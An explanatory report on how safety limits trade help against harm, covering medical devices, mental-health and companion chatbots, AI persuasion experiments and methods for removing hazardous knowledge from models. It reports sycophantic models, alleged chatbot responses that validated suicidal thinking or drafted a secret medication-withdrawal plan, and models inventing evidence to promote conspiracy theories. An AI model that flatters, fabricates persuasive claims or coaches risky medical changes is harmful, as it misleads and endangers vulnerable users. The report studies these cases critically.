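A person with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin for long. Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so ketoacidosis can begin within hours of a pump stopping. A limit that protects them from an overdose can therefore injure them if it triggers by mistake.

Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports a recall of some of Tandem's Mobi insulin pumps. These pumps can wrongly detect a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, so a user who sleeps through the alarm gets no insulin. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

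Other faults kept insulin from reaching patients without involving a limit. According to the FDA, a Tandem phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* attributes 224 injuries to the fault. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* describes small tears in the tubing of some pumps, which let insulin leak out. The controller then overestimates how much insulin is still acting. These reports don't give an injury rate because they don't include how many people used the faulty devices or for how long.

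Measurement errors are harder to catch. The FDA reports that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings below the true glucose level, and that Abbott had linked 860 serious injuries and seven deaths to the problem by 7 January 2026. The FDA warns that people might respond by skipping insulin or eating too much. An automated system would make a similar mistake by cutting the insulin dose.

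A sensor that reads too high makes an overdose more likely. If the woman's true level is 180 mg/dL but the sensor reads 250, the formula allows her 3.4 units, enough to bring her down to 10. Even working sensors in the ASPIRE trial were off by 13.6% on average, so a typical error at 200 mg/dL would be about 27 mg/dL, roughly the amount that half a unit would lower her level.

Software can also make errors even when the sensor readings are accurate. According to a recall notice on It's Recalled, one version of Control-IQ+ miscalculated glucose trends when the sensor temporarily lost its connection, and could give too much or too little insulin. A limit based on the same trend would also have been wrong and would have failed to block the wrong dose.

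Returning to a simple, tested dose is often a better fallback than stopping. During the 2019 trial, Brown and colleagues found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose on restarting. They switched off automatic control for 33 people for up to four weeks, and the pumps went on delivering insulin without it. The FDA record of a later recall likewise includes instructions for users to turn off Control-IQ+ and let the pump follow their programmed settings. If the pump itself breaks, the user needs a pen or syringe.

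### Limits that nurses override

Hospitals use infusion pumps to deliver drugs into patients' veins. A nurse enters the drug and the rate, and a "smart" pump checks the rate against that drug's limits in a stored list called a drug library. If the rate passes a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the rate and continue. If it passes a hard limit, the pump blocks the dose until the nurse changes the rate.

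In *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients*, Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) switched the pumps' warnings on and off in alternating periods on heart-surgery wards. Serious medication errors occurred about 2.4 times per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings and 2.0 times without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nurses often bypassed the drug library or overrode its warnings, and the researchers thought this was probably part of why the warnings didn't reduce errors.

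Like the fixed cap on insulin, these limits don't adjust to the drug's effect on the patient, because the pump usually doesn't measure it. A morphine dose that suits a cancer patient who has taken opioids for months could stop another patient's breathing. A limit low enough to protect the second patient gives false warnings for the first. Nurses who see mostly false warnings learn to dismiss them, so the nurses are not solely to blame. Setting different limits for different wards and connecting pumps to electronic prescriptions should help, but a correct prescription can still become dangerous if the patient's condition changes.

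In patient-controlled pain relief, the patient presses a button for a small dose of an opioid, and the pump then gives no further dose for several minutes, even if she presses again. She will usually become too drowsy to press the button before she has had enough to stop her breathing, so her ability to press it is a crude measure of her condition. This protection fails if a relative, meaning to help, presses the button while she sleeps, because a press no longer shows that she is alert enough for another dose. In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about deaths and injuries caused in this way.

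### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target between the beam and the patient. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in place. In an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical locks prevented this. The Therac-25's designers left out much of that hardware and relied on software.

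In 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake within seconds, but the program was still setting the machine's magnets and missed part of the change. The machine fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to frequent minor faults, so she pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient had probably received around a hundred times the intended dose, and he later died of his injuries.

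Investigators later discovered that the Therac-20's software contained the same error that had killed patients on the Therac-25. At one teaching centre, students' typing mistakes had sometimes blown the Therac-20's fuses, but its hardware shut it down, so nobody was overdosed. This is about as close as accidents are likely to come to a controlled test of hardware safeguards.

The Therac-25's safety checks were part of the software they were meant to guard against. An accident in Yakima, Washington, involved a check that ran only when a counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could hold only 256 values. Every 256th pass therefore returned it to zero and skipped the check. The eventual repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

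### Three conditions for a working limit

The successes and failures of these machines suggest three conditions under which a limit can remove much of the harm and keep most of the benefit.

- **A measurable difference between help and harm.** Something the machine can measure has to distinguish a helpful action from a harmful one before it is too late. Glucose does this well for insulin. The size of a morphine dose does it badly.
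- **A safe fallback.** When the limit blocks an action, whatever happens next must be safe for long enough that someone can fix the problem. A cancer patient can usually come back for radiotherapy tomorrow, so the Therac-20 could simply shut down. An insulin pump needs something better than stopping.
- **Independence from the controller.** The limit must still work when the controller is wrong. That requires separate software or hardware and, ideally, a separate measurement, since a false sensor reading can mislead the controller and the limit together.

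A limit that meets all three doesn't depend on how the controller is inclined to act. If an AI system replaced the program that sets insulin doses, the same limit could block an overdose whether it came from a bad prediction, a hacker or a badly trained model. The limit would also have to guard against too little insulin, perhaps by returning to the programmed dose if the AI withheld insulin for too long.

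Some AI systems already work under limits like these. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Gamble and Gao of DeepMind and Google describe an AI system that adjusted the cooling in Google's data centres. Temperature is easy to measure, a local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The system cut cooling energy by about 30% on average. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that, for safety, they had kept it within a narrower range than necessary and gave up some possible savings.

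The home assistant's pharmacy orders could come close to separating help from harm. The pharmacy can count the tablets it has sent and work out when the woman should need more. If its own computer blocks an early order and passes it to a pharmacist, the assistant can't override the block, and she still has tablets while the pharmacist checks. The pharmacy can't tell from the count whether she is taking the tablets or saving them up, so it would miss some dangerous orders.

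A robot's force sensor meets the first condition for a crushed rib, but not for a walking frame left out of reach.

Advice is much harder to limit in this way. No instrument measures whether a sentence about sleeping tablets will help or hurt the person reading it, since that depends on what she already knows and what she means to do. Silence isn't always a safe fallback either, for example if she is asking because her grandson has just swallowed some. And if the only check on an answer is the model's own judgement, the same mistake can cause both the bad advice and the failure to catch it.

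## Chatbots that comfort, treat and persuade

Suppose the woman tells her home assistant that her daughter has been stealing from her. She may be right, she may have misplaced her purse, or she may be developing dementia, which often causes false beliefs about theft. The assistant's answer could affect whether she phones her daughter, changes the locks or sees a doctor. Any help or harm it does depends on what she believes and feels afterwards.

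### What treatment and manipulation have in common

A chatbot can respond at any hour. That comforts someone who can't sleep, but it also lets a frightened person go over the same suspicion for six hours, even after a friend would have gone to bed.

During a conversation, a chatbot builds up a picture of what the user fears, whom they trust and which arguments persuade them. A therapist needs such a picture to choose examples that a patient will recognise, just as a swindler needs one to choose a story that the victim will believe.

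Chatbots seem warm, whether or not they feel anything. People confide more in a kind listener, which helps because a patient who hides her drinking can't get treatment for it. But warmth also makes advice harder to question, and a chatbot trained to please may show warmth by taking the user's side.

Therapy and manipulation both work by changing beliefs. In cognitive behavioural therapy, one of the best-tested treatments for depression, a patient learns to treat a thought such as "I ruin everything" as a claim and look for evidence against it. An assistant that can find evidence against a belief can usually find evidence for it too. If a user suspects their daughter of stealing and the assistant looks for signs that she is a thief, it will find some, because she has a key and was short of money last spring. The assistant could strengthen a delusion in this way without anyone intending it.

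### Treatment compared with a waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on examples of good therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

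Those percentages describe only the people who used Therabot, and people on the waiting list improved too. By eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points among users and about 4 points among those waiting. Roughly half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot, but the other half is still a substantial benefit.

However, Therabot's benefit was measured against waiting. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done without it. He notes that a waiting list may itself make people worse, since it is stressful to know that a treatment exists and that you can't have it yet. Therabot might have looked less effective next to a human therapist or a support group, but for many people the real alternative is waiting. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental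 Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, as saying that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

The trial also provides little evidence about unsupervised use of such a chatbot, because the researchers monitored the conversations. They warn that without a clinician's oversight these systems can become dangerous to someone in a crisis.

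An earlier chatbot, Tessa, shows how the danger can arise. Psychologists wrote its replies in advance to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, this scripted version reduced worries about weight and shape slightly more than a waiting list did, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The company that ran Tessa later added answers written by a language model. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose weight. The National Eating Disorders Association, the American charity that offered Tessa, took it offline within days.

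A doctor might give the same advice to a patient with type 2 diabetes, but it was dangerous from Tessa because of who was likely to be asking. The script had prevented this mistake, though it had also left Tessa unable to answer questions its writers hadn't foreseen.

### Company and flattery

Most people who confide in a chatbot use an ordinary one, with no clinician involved. Tappin describes experiments on whether this makes them less lonely. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 or an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 or the stranger, and didn't fall in the other two groups. In another, GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did. The experiments didn't compare chatbots with time spent with friends or family, the comparison that would matter most if chatbots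 are replacing them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes.

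People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started. This much-discussed finding is a correlation. People chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may both talk more and feel lonelier. The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and they showed small effects. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, by at most about a tenth of a point on four- or five-point scales. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

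The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to an AI companion for hours. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the trial required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users, is easier to study because researchers can increase or reduce it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed conflicts with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic one became less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less agreeable one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again.

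Tappin objects to the comparison. In one experiment, the researchers had told the less agreeable AI to consider the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would otherwise have sought out such a critic. For the finding that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans, the humans were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, while a friend might be as flattering as a chatbot. This is a good objection to the claim that flattering chatbots make people behave worse than they otherwise would. It doesn't affect the narrower result that a developer can change how willing people are to apologise by changing how much the model agrees with them.

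The ratings are more worrying, because developers use them for training. If people give higher ratings to answers that serve them worse, training on those ratings will produce more such answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

### Signs of crisis

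OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve.

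The figures show how many people could be helped or harmed, but not how ChatGPT affected them. Mental illness is common, and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

Several families have gone to court alleging that ChatGPT made things worse. OpenAI disputes their claims. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it never alerted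 them.

A third suit concerns medicine. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes the case of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that when she asked about reducing her medication, GPT-4o first recommended medical supervision but later drew up a 25-day plan for stopping it. They say it also advised her to hide the change from her doctor and dismissed her symptoms as her brain adjusting. She died in February 2026. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, which does not establish that ChatGPT caused it.

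A court will have to decide what Wan would have done without ChatGPT. She might have stopped the drug anyway, or asked her neurologist, who later said he would not have considered taking her off it. The EU's AI Act raises the same problem. It bans manipulative techniques that lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to define "otherwise". It could mean without AI, with a better-behaved version of the same AI, or with advice from someone else.

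### Arguing for and against a conspiracy

Experiments on persuasion avoid this difficulty because researchers can randomly assign the same model to argue for or against the same belief. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether the same conversational skill can be used both to help and to harm.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People who instead talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

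Unlike that study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. They chose people who were unsure about a theory, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways that could have distorted the comparison. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated it again. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table gives the results of the three experiments with GPT-4o.

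| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | Share of claims that were false (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the model without safeguards.

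One participant thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave him invented evidence, he was 99% sure. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%. Participants in general also ended up believing the theory less than at the start. This is encouraging, but the researchers immediately corrected the false claims for everyone they had misled, which somebody spreading lies would not do.

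Compared with the standard model, simply telling the model to be accurate removed about 62% of the harmful effect and kept about 85% of the helpful effect. The small loss in the helpful effect could be due to chance. This is unusually strong evidence against the trade-off claim.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory while presenting accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model, because few true facts support a false theory.

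A model can still mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. To support a conspiracy theory, for example, it can mention that the government has kept secrets about other matters and leave out all the evidence against the theory. Fact-checking each sentence separately won't catch this, and paltering probably explains much of the remaining 4.6 points.

A greater weakness is that anyone who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out. Truthfulness is a design constraint in this report's sense only if it is built into the model. The fourth experiment, in which the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, suggests that this is possible. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, complied in most conversations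 and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

The same experiment found a difference between what people believed and what they would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points after the model argued against the theory, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after it argued for the theory. People may be more careful about false claims when their reputation is at stake, though these posts were imaginary.

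### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They found little sign that the models persuaded people mainly by exploiting what they knew about them. If they had, developers might have to choose between personal help and safety from manipulation. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a percentage point to the average change in opinion. Instructing it to use facts and evidence worked much better, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

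The extra facts were often wrong. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training smaller models to be more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. But the errors seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. A rule against false claims should therefore make an honest chatbot little less persuasive, as the conspiracy experiments also found.

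Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

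The AI had an advantage because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Length and speed limits would therefore reduce persuasion, but they resemble the fixed cap on insulin, which blocks a dose whether or not the patient needs it. They would presumably weaken a chatbot that corrects a false belief about vaccines as much as one that spreads it. A truthfulness rule works better because many helpful and harmful arguments differ in accuracy, which can be measured.

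Users can't be relied on to notice that difference. In the same experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. Participants in the conspiracy study even rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial. Something other than the user has to check the claims, such as a separate system that compares them with reliable sources.

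These effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Tappin, who worked on both studies, adds that few people outside a paid survey will discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes. That is reassuring about election campaigns, but less so about companion chatbots, whose users choose to come back every day.

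### What the other limits cost

Chatbots can flatter people less without losing their trust. In the conspiracy study, people's trust in AI rose after a model argued against something they half believed, though it rose more after a model agreed with them. Less flattery is probably a loss for people who value the warmth itself, like the users who found GPT-4o's successor cold. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance by about 80%, but it did not report whether users became less dependent or more lonely.

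OpenAI trained its new model to direct people who talk about suicide or self-harm to helplines and other professional support. On difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI built its newer tests around cases that existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. This probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because a model's replies vary and some of the old failures would not have recurred anyway. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, which is a smaller but more convincing gain. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

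A chatbot that replies well in a test may also do worse in a long conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down as a conversation went on. It later reported over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. None of these figures measures what happened to the people who received the replies.

Crisis referral also has a downside, because real crises are rare among users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that about 150 of every 100,000 weekly users show explicit signs. The detector would flag 135 of them along with about 1,000 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. Showing a helpline number to a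 thousand people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to a thousand homes would do a lot, and people who feared such a visit might stop confiding in anyone.

Session limits have much weaker evidence behind them. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions but published no separate result for them. Heavy use is linked to loneliness, which makes a limit seem sensible, but Fang and colleagues' trial can't show that shorter sessions would make anyone less lonely. A strict cut-off at two in the morning might lead someone to go to sleep, but it might also leave them alone in a crisis, so a reminder or an offer to contact someone is safer.

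Age limits are similarly hard to judge. The Habib family wants OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe for them. In November 2025 Character.AI, a large companion service, stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations. The Therabot trial and the persuasion experiments enrolled only adults, so they don't measure how much harm an age limit would prevent or how much help it would take away. Without a chatbot, a teenager who can't tell his parents something may have nobody to talk to, or he may tell a school counsellor instead.

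Wan's parents argue that OpenAI's rule on prescription drug advice should have been as firm as its rule on reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They point out that under OpenAI's rulebook for its models, no user can unlock the reproduction of copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority.

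A ban on all such advice would have blocked the alleged plan. But it could also block a warning that suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug is dangerous, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A narrower rule would let the model explain what a drug does and what can happen if a patient stops taking it, but never write a schedule for changing a dose without a doctor's approval. This is similar to letting the home assistant reorder only what a doctor has prescribed, but here there is no pharmacy computer outside the conversation to enforce the limit. OpenAI would have to test the rule on people who talk to the model as much as Wan did. Her parents say she exchanged 10,761 messages with it in one month.

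## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Training a chatbot to answer more carefully leaves its knowledge in place. Developers have also tried to build models that lack the knowledge a harmful act requires, so that a persistent user has nothing to extract. Such a model would be safe in this respect even if it were willing to help with the act. These attempts directly test the shared-means claim.

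### Leaving it out of the training text

In data filtering, a program scores each document in the training text for dangerous content and discards those above a threshold. The developer then trains a model from scratch on the rest. Training from scratch is expensive, so researchers mostly test filtering on small models. These couldn't help anyone build a weapon even without the filter, so researchers test them with questions about related facts that are safe to publish. The usual test, WMDP, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

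The best-known experiment is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list of keywords such as "pathogen". The strict filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the last stage of training, they also tried a looser filter, in which a second program checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The checking program used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

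The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. That score overstates what it knew, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a harder version, which scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On 53 other subjects, including law and history, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

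This is good evidence that filtering can remove a body of knowledge without making a model worse at unrelated subjects. It is weaker evidence about related ones. The 53 subjects include no biology. Virology is where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss, but the separate test of harmless biology leaves it out because it overlaps too much with the dangerous questions.

Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medium-sized model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.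 The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, though, so the experiment shows only a modest reduction.

Chen and colleagues could remove more by lowering the threshold, but the model then got worse at harmless subjects, starting with chemistry and biology. The program that best spotted harmful documents in a preliminary test made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second check, and the model ended up knowing slightly more about weapons than it did with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents in the test were too unlike real ones.

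Filters also throw away a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the program O'Brien and colleagues used to check documents is set to catch 98% of the hazardous ones, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. One remedy is to filter tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. If a news story about a war contains two sentences about a disease, a token filter can hide those sentences and keep the rest.

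Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering by using it to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine is a convenient stand-in for weapons because it is a large subject that small models can learn. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The largest token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

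Some developers filter the training data of commercial models, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of a model whose weights it published. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies reveal very little about such work.

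Models that work with DNA instead of language raise the same issue. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model with up to 40 billion parameters trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism, left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. As a result, its predictions about mutations in human viruses were little better than guesses. That makes it less useful for designing a dangerous virus, but also for predicting how influenza will change when preparing next winter's vaccine, and for gene therapy, in which doctors use harmless viruses that infect human cells to carry genes into patients.

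### Taking it out afterwards

Unlearning changes a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one. A common method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes text on the dangerous subject, and keeps that activity as it was for other text. As a result, the model responds to dangerous questions as if the input were noise.

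*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compared several unlearning methods on models with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It found a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability, although some methods balanced the two better than others.

Average test scores can understate how much useful knowledge a model loses when dangerous knowledge is removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. But if a model fell from 60% to guessing in one of those subjects and stayed the same in the rest, its average over the subjects would drop by only about 0.6 points.

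This method also redirects the model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. It stops the model from using the knowledge but doesn't remove it, despite the word "unlearning" in the title. Methods that do change the weights often have a similar result. Teaching a model knowledge it never learned is generally much harder than restoring knowledge it has unlearned, but both are possible.

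*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering with unlearning and with its own method, which starts by filtering out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step on some of the discarded documents with the sign of the update reversed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary training in between keeps the model usable.

The table shows how much each method increased the error of models with about a billion parameters, compared with an unfiltered model. The error is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, so a larger increase means a greater loss of knowledge.

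| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Biology as a share of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 35% |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 33% |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 24% |
| Filtering documents, with reversed steps | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 14% |

Every method damaged biology several times as much as general subjects, although none was meant to remove it. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage. Reversed steps removed more medicine than token filtering did but damaged biology only about half as much, which is evidence against the idea that each gain in safety requires a fixed loss of useful knowledge.

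### Storing it where it can be deleted

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls where in the network it stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Normally any piece of training text can change weights throughout the network. Gradient routing restricts which weights can change:

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for a subject such as virology and labels the virology documents in the training text.
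2. When the model trains on a virology document, it can use everything it knows to make its predictions, but the adjustments go entirely or mainly to the reserved part.
3. When it trains on other text, the reserved part is usually switched off, so the model's general abilities don't come to depend on it.
4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part or switches it off.

The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that labels don't have to be perfect. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model is already good at virology by the time it trains on an unlabelled virology paper, so most of the learning from that paper happens there too.

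Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a small model trained to write children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

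Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method removed more biology than either filter, and it weakened the model in those neighbouring subjects more than the first filter but less than the stricter one. On general subjects, the model did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power. Their model was too small to give meaningful results on a test like WMDP, so they could measure only how well it predicted text.

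In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four can be switched on or off separately, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital laboratory could use a version with virology but not nuclear physics. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the difference between on and off grew with the size of the model.

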